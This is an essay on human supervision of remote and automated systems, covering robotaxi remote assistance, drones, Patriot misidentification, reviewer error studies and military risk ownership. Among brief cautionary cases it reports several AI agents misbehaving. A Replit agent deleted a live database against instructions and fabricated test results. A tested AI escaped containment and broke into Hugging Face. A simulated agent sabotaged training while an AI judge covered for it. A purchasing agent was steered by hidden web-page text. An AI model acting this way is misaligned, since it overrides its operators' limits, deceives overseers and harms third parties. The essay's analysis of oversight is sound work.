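The advantage of sharing disappears if something makes all the cars send a request at once. Each agent then has 40 requests to answer, the average wait is about 20 minutes, and the last car waits 39 minutes. To reach every car within two minutes, the company would need 14 agents for every 40 cars instead of one.

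A backlog also continues after the surge that caused it. If each agent receives 80 requests in an hour, 20 cars are still waiting for each agent at the end of it. Even if requests then fall back to 20 an hour, the agent needs another half hour to clear the backlog.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits at the junction for an answer.

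Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the vehicles' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of more than eight per vehicle, so one car could have sent several requests.

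Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were due to ordinary traffic. People had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than vehicles, and The Voice of San Francisco points out that some vehicles stopped more than once.

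*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of fire crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The same event had overloaded both the agents who help the cars and the hotline for getting cars moved.

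Complaints to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Either a backlog or gridlocked streets would produce that pattern. More agents would not have solved every problem, since the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo in the way at 2:20 pm, well before requests surged.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. A scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a line and the agent answers the last one first, that car still can't move. Treating each request separately can therefore waste the agents' time when they are busiest.

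Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's filing partly supports him, since the cars could mostly handle dark traffic lights but waited for confirmation that the company could not give quickly enough. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. The company can also notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

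Letting cars pass dark traffic lights without waiting for remote advice should shorten the queue more cheaply than hiring agents for a rare emergency. But it also removes a human check when the streets are unusually confusing. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that doesn't wait for advice has to recognise the officer itself. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they handled such junctions badly.

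An earthquake could be worse because it might cut the link as well as the power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars usually pull over if they lose contact, but a car in heavy traffic may not have room to do so.

Spreading a fleet over many cities helps with local emergencies, because agents can switch from quiet cities to the one that needs help. It would not help if a shared software fault stopped cars everywhere. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

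### Ground robots and drone crews in Ukraine

In war, an enemy tries to break the link and kill the people using it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025, armed ground robots in Ukraine held frontline positions for 45 days while their operators controlled them from safe locations. The article gives little detail about how anyone verified this or its other claims from Ukraine.

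The robots needed reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. The article doesn't identify who reloaded them. If soldiers did, remote control had replaced a constant presence at the front with repeated trips to it. Four soldiers holding a position for 45 days spend 4,320 person-hours there. Two soldiers making 22 two-hour trips spend 88, about 2% of that. Moving in the open may be much more dangerous than sitting in a trench, but even if each hour were ten times as risky, the total risk would fall by about 80%.

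Drone crews have been less fortunate. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts them well behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. The 70% figure covers one brigade's worst week, and without the number of operators it can't be turned into a general rate. But it shows that operators can be in danger even at a distance from the front, since an enemy who can't easily stop thousands of cheap drones has good reason to target the few people who fly them.

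Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants crews to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country. That would put the crews out of reach of most attacks, but a longer link usually adds delay and equipment that can fail.

The enemy can also jam the link with radio noise. Like a power cut, jamming affects every drone in the area at once, which is a problem when the drones share staff. The enemy can also exploit whatever the drones are programmed to do when they lose contact. If they turn back, the enemy can protect a target by placing a jammer beside it. If they fly on and attack, nobody can call them off when a civilian car pulls up.

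Designers respond by letting the machine do more by itself. The Cipher Brief describes autonomy in Ukraine as mostly a way to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide a drone over the last stretch to a target that a human has chosen. Designers can decide separately whether a drone may navigate without a link and whether it may attack without one. But a human would most want to be able to stop an attack drone during that last stretch.

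### When remote control only moves the risk

Remote control clearly lowers the total risk when the operator is out of reach of the danger and the machine does no harm if it stops. A bomb-disposal robot meets both conditions fairly well. It moves slowly enough that a short delay matters little, and if the link fails while people are kept clear of the bomb, the team can usually wait and try again.

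On a battlefield, the enemy may still be able to reach the operator. In an invented example, four soldiers hold a position and each has a 1% chance of being killed or wounded per day, so the expected number of casualties is 0.04 a day. A robot replaces them, and its two operators work a few kilometres back at a daily risk of 0.5% each, which reduces expected casualties to 0.01 a day. If the enemy then starts hunting operators and their risk rises to 2% each, the total returns to 0.04. The army would have moved the danger from its infantry to its operators without reducing it, and operators may take longer to train than infantry.

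The remote operator of a robotaxi is safe, so slow help puts other people at risk. Robotaxis may still reduce harm overall. Engadget cites an insurance industry institute's finding that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year. Fewer crashes don't help a patient waiting for a blocked ambulance, however, and Waymo could have prevented part of the delay that night by suspending its service sooner or keeping the hotline staffed. The SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. A useful test would be to send help requests from every car in a district at once and time how long the last one waits.

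## Human supervision of automated action

A reliable link and enough staff only ensure that somebody is available to supervise a machine. The supervisor still has to recognise a harmful action and stop it in time. In recent experiments, people in this role often missed errors, and many were confident that they had missed none.

### Approval and veto

A person can supervise a machine by approval, where it waits for them to agree to each action ("human in the loop" in military writing), or by veto, where it goes ahead unless they stop it ("human on the loop"). The Cipher Brief describes two Ukrainian systems that differ in whether a person must approve each action. The Avengers software picks out possible targets from drone and camera feeds, and people validate them before anyone attacks. The Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones in the air, doesn't need a person to approve each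 interception.

The difference matters most when the supervisor fails to respond. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 would do harm. Its supervisor judges correctly every time but is too busy to look at 5% of the actions. If every action needs approval, about 50 a day are left waiting, nearly all of them harmless. If actions go ahead unless vetoed, the same 50 proceed, and a harmful one gets through about every two days. Approval therefore suits work that can wait, while a veto makes more sense when delay is dangerous, as in defending against an incoming drone.

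A supervisor needs enough time, the competence to judge the machine's action, a working way to intervene, and information that doesn't come only from the machine. Even an expert with an hour to spare can't check a target if the only evidence is the machine's own label for it.

### Seconds per decision

The time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

seconds per decision = number of reviewers × seconds each one works/number of decisions.

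According to The Cipher Brief, Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. At that rate, one person working 40 hours a week would have 12 seconds to review each asset. To spend five minutes on each, the army would need 1,000 hours of review a week, or 25 full-time reviewers.

These figures assume that someone must examine every item. In practice, commanders have limited ammunition and will attack only some of what the software finds, so each decision to attack may get more time. But if reviewers skim 12,000 items to choose which deserve attention, they can make mistakes at that stage too.

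The same pressure exists in American targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, software that helps the US military identify targets. With it, a cell of 20 people performed about as well as one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the two cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for about 100 times as many. The thought given to each target may have fallen by less than that, because much of the larger staff's work was probably finding and passing on information. To know whether its reviewers have enough time, an army has to measure how long they spend judging targets, separately from the time the software saves on other work.

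### The Tornado that looked like a missile

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains how the system mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

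The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met those criteria when it began descending towards its base. The computer also checked whether the aircraft's identification system replied to a coded radio signal, which would have shown that the Tornado was friendly, but no reply came. The inquiry concluded that the identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning.

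The battery's computer had classified a Tornado aircraft as a missile, and the radar screen showed it coming straight at the soldiers. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, using the word to mean that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The crew made the decision to fire and could have prevented the accident by holding fire,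 but they were short of time and information, and their training had not prepared them well for false alarms. The Ministry of Defence says that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

The crew also needed to know how often such alarms were likely to be right. Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 objects, one of which is an anti-radiation missile. The computer recognises the missile but also misclassifies 1% of the other 999 as missiles. Only one of its roughly 11 alarms is real, so each has about a 9% chance of being correct. If a wrong launch and a missed missile would kill about the same number of people, then by the formula used earlier for rockets, the crew should fire only if the chance is above 50%. In the inquiry's view, the criteria for classifying an object as a missile should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Alarms would then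 have been more likely to be real before any soldier had to judge them.

In a separate incident, Patriots also destroyed one American aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that they appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles as well, so two of the 11 objects they hit, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that soldiers should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The Tornado case supports this only in part, because the soldiers there did make the choice, and a greater role would have helped them only if they had also had better information and training.

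People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers have recently studied how people supervise software agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code with little human involvement. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that caused an automatic check to fail in two, and had a silent error that the check missed in two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

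The programmers missed 43 (61%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the faulty code at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one, so a manager could not have found the bad reviews by asking the reviewers how sure they were.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code, so the comparison doesn't show that a longer review would have caught the other errors.

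A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task immediately after a failed check, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a similar effect would be a serious problem for anyone supervising a reliable machine, which may perform thousands of actions between visible failures.

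Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent errors and beginners caught 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. When an employer chooses a supervisor, the ability to do the work may matter more than familiarity with the tool. Participants' success rate also rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. This suggests that telling reviewers what they missed can help, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

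Supervisors learn little from experience if they notice only the minor failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways an agent might mishandle a task. The users thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. These opinions fit the results with silent errors, but they don't measure what the users could detect.

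Reviewers who see the machine's suggestion can also trust it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answering difficult questions adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough to serve as a safeguard.

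The effort needed to disagree also affects how well people supervise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. If a supervisor can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, the design encourages approval. Requiring the same short explanation for either answer would remove that bias but would slow every decision.

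The effect of time pressure on supervisors is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, cites some research in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and some in which it made them rely on it less. A rushed supervisor can end up accepting everything or ignoring the machine and guessing, either of which makes the review less useful.

Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then received advice and could change the answer. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets changed about 8% of their answers to match it and civilians changed about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Both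 figures may understate the problem, because participants whose first answer matched the wrong advice had no reason to switch.

The comparison doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets knew more about AI. The test was also a simple picture-matching exercise in which nobody could die. The Patriot crew had military training too, and part of it had taught them to trust the machine.

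### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing every action can cost more than the errors it prevents. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of this trade-off. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action. Let b measure how far errors spread when later unreviewed actions build on them. The average cost per action is

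T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba).

The first term is the cost of reviewing, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. If b is 1.5 and nobody reviews anything, the average action causes 2.5 times as much harm as it would if errors did not spread.

To find the cheapest share, take the derivative of T and set it to zero:

−c + h + 2bha = 0, so a = (c − h)/(2bh).

This is the best share if it lies between 0 and 1. If h is at least c, the operator should review everything. Once c exceeds h(1 + 2b), the best choice is to review nothing. With b at 1.5, this happens when a review costs more than four times the expected harm. Darapaneni and colleagues write that reviewing nothing is never the best choice when errors spread, but their formula contradicts this.

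The model assumes that a reviewer catches every error, which the programmers in the experiment did not come close to doing. If the reviewer misses a share m of the harm, each reviewed action costs c + mh instead of c. Ignoring any spread from the missed errors, the best share becomes

a = (c − (1 − m)h)/(2bh).

The table compares the two formulas for an invented agent whose actions cost £10 each to review, with b at 1.5.

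| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Best share to leave unreviewed, perfect reviewer | Best share to leave unreviewed, reviewer who misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 100% | 100% |
| £3 | 78% | 98% |
| £5 | 33% | 53% |
| £8 | 8% | 28% |
| £12 | 0% | 14% |

A poor reviewer justifies less review because each £10 spent prevents less harm, but an operator should be careful about cutting review for that reason. If the expected harm is £100 per action, a £10 review that misses 60% of it brings the total cost, including the remaining harm, to £70. A £20 review that misses only 10% brings it to £30, so the better review is worth paying for. The operator may also have the option of not using the machine, which the formula leaves out.

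Darapaneni and colleagues present the model as conceptual and say that nobody has measured its parameters. It can show which way the answer moves when a parameter changes, but an operator who guessed the parameters and reported that 78% of actions needed no review would be claiming far too much precision.

The example of a purchasing agent shows why the spread of errors matters. The agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without approval. Hidden text in a supplier's web page causes it to ignore a rival supplier, and it places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the firm overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. A weekly review would have stopped the agent after about ten orders and limited the loss to around 83,000 rupees, without requiring the firm to approve each purchase.

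The best share also differs between types of action. An agent that sorts a firm's documents and also pays its suppliers might need approval only for payments. Giving both the same level of review wastes effort on the documents or checks the payments too little. Where the law requires a person to decide, the operator has to provide one even if, by the formula, it isn't worth the money.

When only equipment is at stake, the owner can do nearly all the review before the action. The Autosub3 team did this before sending the vehicle under the ice shelf, where nobody could approve or veto its movements.

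### How a failure becomes harm

An operator can reduce harm by making the machine fail less often or by catching more of its failures before they have any effect. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the two in a formula:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × S,

where P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that the failure leads to harm at automation level A, and S is the average loss when harm occurs.

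Suppose an agent makes a faulty payment once in 1,000 transactions, half of the faulty payments go through, and each one that does costs £10,000. The expected loss is £5 per transaction. Better software that halved the number of faulty payments would reduce the loss to £2.50, and so would a check that halved the share of them that go through. Doing both would reduce it to £1.25. Since either measure alone saves the same amount, an operator can choose between them by comparing their costs.

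The formula assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the machine fails. This may not be true, because a company might test a fully automatic system more thoroughly or use it for more unusual cases. Better software can also make human review less effective, because reviewers who see fewer failures may grow less alert and miss a larger share of those that remain.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the framework with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440m in 45 minutes in 2012. A mistake in installing new software reactivated old code, which placed orders until people stopped it. They calculate that the probability of failure was about 98% by working backwards from the size of the loss, but a single disaster isn't enough to establish how likely it was. They also estimate that closer oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74m, but this depends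 on an assumed 15% chance that a failure would lead to harm. They have not tested the framework on data.

The Knight case is better evidence of the value of a fast stop. Knight lost an average of almost $10m a minute. If the losses built up at a steady rate, halting trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $49m. No reviewer could have approved each order at the speed the system was trading. A limit on total losses that stopped trading automatically would have needed no judgement about individual orders, much as an automated flight safety system checks a rocket only against fixed limits.

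### Taking back control after an error

Errors by software agents may come in clusters, because an agent that has misunderstood something may use the mistake in its next step. If they do, a supervisor could watch an agent more closely after an error and relax later. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

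rate of errors = usual rate + a fading amount for each past error.

Suppose an agent usually makes 0.5 errors an hour. Each error raises that rate by two an hour, and the increase halves every ten minutes, so the rate is 2.5 just after an error and 1.5 ten minutes later. If supervision costs £60 an hour and prevents errors that would cost £40 each, it pays for itself while the rate is above 1.5. The supervisor should therefore take over for ten minutes after a single error, or for 20 minutes after two in quick succession. If handing over control is expensive, short interventions may not be worth it.

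Yan and colleagues used the logs of coding agents on five software projects to test whether past errors help predict new ones. They fitted their model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. It predicted the timing of errors better than a similar model that ignored past errors, giving each actual error roughly 20% more probability (90% interval about 6% to 40%). Accounting for past errors also improved predictions in a second set of 950 agent runs, with 270 failures.

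That is reasonable early evidence that recent errors are a useful warning. But Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because they selected the sessions and the error labels were provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since some sessions may have involved harder work.

There is much less evidence for their method of deciding when to take over. In simulations it did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. But the researchers built the simulations assuming that errors cluster and that checking reduces the clustering, so the results don't show that the method would work with real agents and supervisors. They also assumed that supervisors learn of errors promptly. A supervisor who misses most silent errors would take over too late, or not at all.

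Some warnings are clear enough to act on without a model. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results, and a supervisor who noticed this could have removed its access to the database immediately. Even better, as Yan and colleagues point out, an operator can limit the agent's permissions and keep it away from live systems from the start.

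### Human control of weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023. According to The Cipher Brief, it permits weapons that select and attack targets under human supervision when a defence must act quickly, especially to protect bases and other military assets from mass attacks.

A system may be allowed to fire unless a supervisor vetoes the shot because there can be too little time to approve each one. Suppose 20 attack drones will reach a base in 60 seconds. If one supervisor must approve every shot, that leaves three seconds for each drone. If each approval takes six seconds, the system can't fire at ten of the drones before they arrive. Under a veto, the system can fire at all 20, and the supervisor can spend the minute on the one or two that might be friendly aircraft. The veto is then more useful than approval, provided that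 the supervisor has other information about those aircraft and the system leaves enough time to stop a shot.

The case for automated attacks without human approval is much weaker when the target will still be there in an hour. Waiting carries less risk, and the people near the target may be civilians. The Cipher Brief suggests reserving human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and requiring a short statement for each type of mission that explains where people are involved in the process and why.

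People disagree about whether approval gives real control even then. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can't properly examine, and says this has already happened in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues doubt part of that account. They say early reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

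If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders' choice of threshold mattered more than the operator's decision. Suppose commanders allow attacks on anyone the software identifies with at least 90% confidence, and the software's confidence is accurate. Among targets identified with exactly 90% confidence, one in ten is the wrong person, even if every operator follows the rules and takes as long as necessary. Giving operators more time would help only if they also had other evidence and permission to refuse. A policy that requires human judgement therefore has to cover the commanders' threshold as well as the final approval.

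International statements have focused more on training. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2023 political declaration, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, that urges states to train users of military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Their experiment gives some reason to think such training could work, but a training requirement doesn't show how well a particular team performs under its real workload.

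An army could measure how often its reviewers catch the software's mistakes by adding false targets to the ones they see, with safeguards that prevent anyone from firing at the false ones. By the calculation used earlier for flight safety systems, a team would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%. The false targets would have to be as convincing as the software's real mistakes. Reviewers would also have to see them at the pace of an actual operation, because a team that caught all 29 with five minutes for each might miss most of them with 12 seconds.

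## Who may accept the risk, and who bears it

Every supervisor works within limits that somebody else has accepted. Some risk remains after an operator has taken every reasonable precaution. Engineers call this the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Careful organisations record the risk and have a named person with enough authority sign for it and review it when conditions change.

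### The British military's duty holders

In the British armed forces, officers called duty holders sign for the risks of flying, including those of drones. They have a personal legal duty of care towards anyone their aircraft might harm, including the public. The system was introduced after Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of an RAF Nimrod. The Military Aviation Authority's rule *RA 1020* describes three levels of duty holder. A delivery duty holder usually has the rank of an air station commander, an operating duty holder is a two-star officer, and the senior duty holder is the head of the service.

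The greater the risk, the more senior the officer who must own it. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* grades each risk by its likelihood and its worst credible outcome. The owners for each grade, excluding minor injuries, are as follows.

| Likelihood | Serious injury | One or two deaths among staff doing the work | Three or more such deaths, or one death among the public |
|---|---|---|---|
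| Several times a year | Operating | Senior | Senior |
| At least once a year | Operating | Operating | Senior |
| At least once in ten years | Delivery | Operating | Operating |
| Unlikely in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Operating |

Suppose a drone could kill someone on the ground but is unlikely to do so in ten years. The station commander can accept the risk if it falls on only one or two of the ground crew, but the decision must go to a two-star officer if the victim could be a member of the public.

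The last column doesn't distinguish one public death from fifty. A separate rule partly makes up for this. If a risk could cause public or political alarm, for instance because many people might die at once, only the head of the service can accept it, after informing the Defence Secretary.

The table shows who owns a risk, not whether the risk is acceptable. The duty holder still has to show that any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate and that the remaining risk is in proportion to the expected benefit. The record must list the precautions that the duty holder rejected as grossly disproportionate, with reasons. Damage to equipment, such as a drone, doesn't affect the grade, but the duty holder can still consider the equipment's cost when weighing a precaution.

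Splitting a danger into small entries could keep it from reaching senior officers. Suppose a station commander owns ten separate faults, each likely to kill one of the ground crew about once in 20 years. Each is a low risk, but together they would kill someone about every two years. A single entry with that level of risk would go to a two-star officer. The rules therefore tell duty holders to consider the total risk as well as each entry, and operating duty holders keep a combined record.

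New duty holders must review the risks they inherit and satisfy themselves that each is acceptable. They must also reopen a decision whenever something casts doubt on its assumptions. A 2026 amendment to RA 1210 changed only its terminology, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment*. The military's procurement body, DE&S, has the same three levels, with its chief executive at the top.

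### When the owner keeps the machine and others bear the harm

Approval by a senior officer or executive doesn't remove a conflict of interest, because they may want the machine back as much as a junior one does. Autosub3's director could decide what probability of loss was acceptable because his institute would bear the loss. But an owner who flies a machine over other people is also deciding how much risk those people bear.

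Suppose a small survey firm is flying a £20,000 drone that may have a fault. If the drone is faulty and flies on, it will do £5m of harm to people below. The firm should ditch the drone once the chance of a fault exceeds 0.4%, according to the stopping formula used for rockets, V/(V + H), where V is the drone's value and H is the harm. But if the firm expects to pay nothing for the harm, it has no financial reason to ditch the drone.

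Software can create the same conflict. In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that no human individually directed the system's roughly 17,600 actions. But OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI stood to learn from the test, while Hugging Face, a third party, suffered the break-in.

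People too junior to accept a machine's risk should still be able to stop it. If the survey firm had hired its drone and the pilot had to phone the hire company before ditching it, the drone would fly another 1.8 km during a two-minute call at 15 metres per second. The pilot would also be calling the company that stood to lose the drone. Under the British rule, duty holders at all three levels should halt routine flying if they can't show that the risk is acceptable, and they don't have to ask a commander first.

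### A safety officer outside the mission

An independent safety officer can judge a risk without having to deliver the mission. In the British system, duty holders form a chain alongside the ordinary chain of command. Commanders may not direct or try to influence duty holders' safety decisions. If a duty holder and an operational commander disagree seriously, the dispute can go as high as the Chief of the Defence Staff.

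The separation is incomplete, because a station commander who is also a duty holder may have to both get aircraft into the air and judge whether they should fly. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1022*, each operating duty holder has a Senior Operator, an experienced aviator who gives independent advice. But the duty holder chooses the Senior Operator, who may therefore hesitate to disagree. The regulator provides an outside check by endorsing the appointment of delivery and operating duty holders.

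An operational commander can still order a flight outside the duty holder's limits when the need is urgent, such as sending a drone into bad weather to find a missing patrol. The commander, rather than the duty holder, then takes responsibility for the risk and must justify the decision, afterwards if there is no time before. The Military Aviation Authority considers 72 hours the longest reasonable period for flying outside the limits in all but the most exceptional circumstances.

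DeBardeleben recommends a similar separation for software agents, so that the process proposing an action is never the only one reviewing it. A second AI may not provide this separation. In a simulation by the AI company Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because the judge shared the agent's objection. A reviewer needs different information or a different task from the system it reviews, and preferably both.

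### Liability and insurance

Liability makes the owner pay for the harm, so the owner has a reason to prevent it. But an owner can't pay more than it has. If the survey firm's assets are £500,000, it can lose only that much from a £5m accident. If it considered only cost, it would wait until the chance of a fault reached 3.8%, almost ten times the proper threshold.

Insurance can pay the victims in full but may make the firm less careful. If a policy covers all the harm to victims but not the loss of the drone, the firm loses £20,000 by ditching the drone and nothing by flying on. An insurer that covers both losses wants the firm to ditch the drone at the 0.4% threshold, because it will pay for either the drone or the victims, and it can make that a condition of the policy.

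The insurer can also make the firm pay the same share of either loss. If that share is 1%, ditching the drone costs the firm £200 and an accident costs it £50,000. The firm's own threshold is 200/50,200, again 0.4%.

Premiums can also influence the route. If one flight in 100,000 over a town ends in a £5m accident, the insurer has to charge £50 a flight to cover it. Over farmland with a hundredth as many people, the same cover costs about 50p. The firm then has a reason to avoid the town even if no rule requires it to.

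These incentives depend on whether victims can prove what happened and whether the insurer can see how the firm flies. Liability also takes effect after the harm. DeBardeleben accepts that organisations should be liable for their AI systems, but argues that they must turn that liability into controls that work before an action goes through. For the survey firm, this could mean a written rule for ditching the drone and a flight log that the firm can't edit.

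### A regulator's approval

A regulator can refuse an operation before anyone is at risk, and it doesn't lose money if the machine stays on the ground. When an operation is approved, the approving body accepts the residual risk, according to the University of York's *Risk acceptance*. Some regulators have clear criteria for accepting risk, such as the British test of gross disproportion. Others may have to rely on more ad hoc justification, which makes it harder for an applicant to know what evidence to collect.

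Regulators have their own reasons to misjudge risk. People will blame a regulator for approving a drone flight that kills someone, but if it refuses the flight and a steeplejack falls from the chimney instead, few people will connect the fall with the refusal. A regulator therefore needs to count the danger of the work that a machine would replace, as the National Academies committee urged the FAA to do. Regulators also depend on the operator for much of their evidence, so their approval is independent only to the extent that they can check that evidence.

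A regulator's order can also stop more than it was meant to. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. Operators that may have to restrict a system at short notice should plan how to do so without shutting it down completely.

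### Workers, soldiers and passers-by

A limit on risk can reasonably depend on whether the people exposed know about the danger, can refuse it and gain anything from it. A steeplejack knows that climbing is dangerous, can turn the job down and gets paid for it. But if the employer says the risk of serious injury is 1 in 50,000 when it is 1 in 5,000, the steeplejack has agreed to only a tenth of the actual risk. Consent also doesn't excuse an employer from taking cheap precautions, since somebody who agrees to climb a chimney hasn't agreed to do it on a worn rope.

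A soldier may understand the danger but can't simply decline an order, so somebody else has to weigh the risk on the soldier's behalf. The Military Aviation Authority requires a defined benefit in proportion to the risk, and adds that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war. Suppose a supply drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a soldier when it lands. That could be acceptable for a unit that has run out of ammunition, because the soldiers at risk are the ones who need the delivery. The same risk would be hard to justify on an exercise when a lorry could bring the supplies.

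A civilian living beside the landing site gains nothing directly from the ammunition, so the unit's need is a much weaker reason for exposing them to the same risk. Passers-by often don't know a machine is there. Warning signs help if people can easily go another way, but a commuter whose only route to the station passes under the drone still has no choice about the risk.

These differences justify a stricter limit for the public than for workers, though they don't determine how much stricter. The British rules put one public death in the same category as three or more deaths among the staff involved. The FAA accepts ten times as much individual risk for people working on neighbouring operations as for the public. The two figures measure different things, but both sets of rules give the public more protection.

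The British rules distinguish people by their part in the operation, but not by whether they are soldiers under orders or contractors who could resign. An off-duty soldier under the flight path therefore counts as a third party, which is sensible because joining the army doesn't mean accepting the risk from every drone that flies overhead.

### Signing for an opaque system

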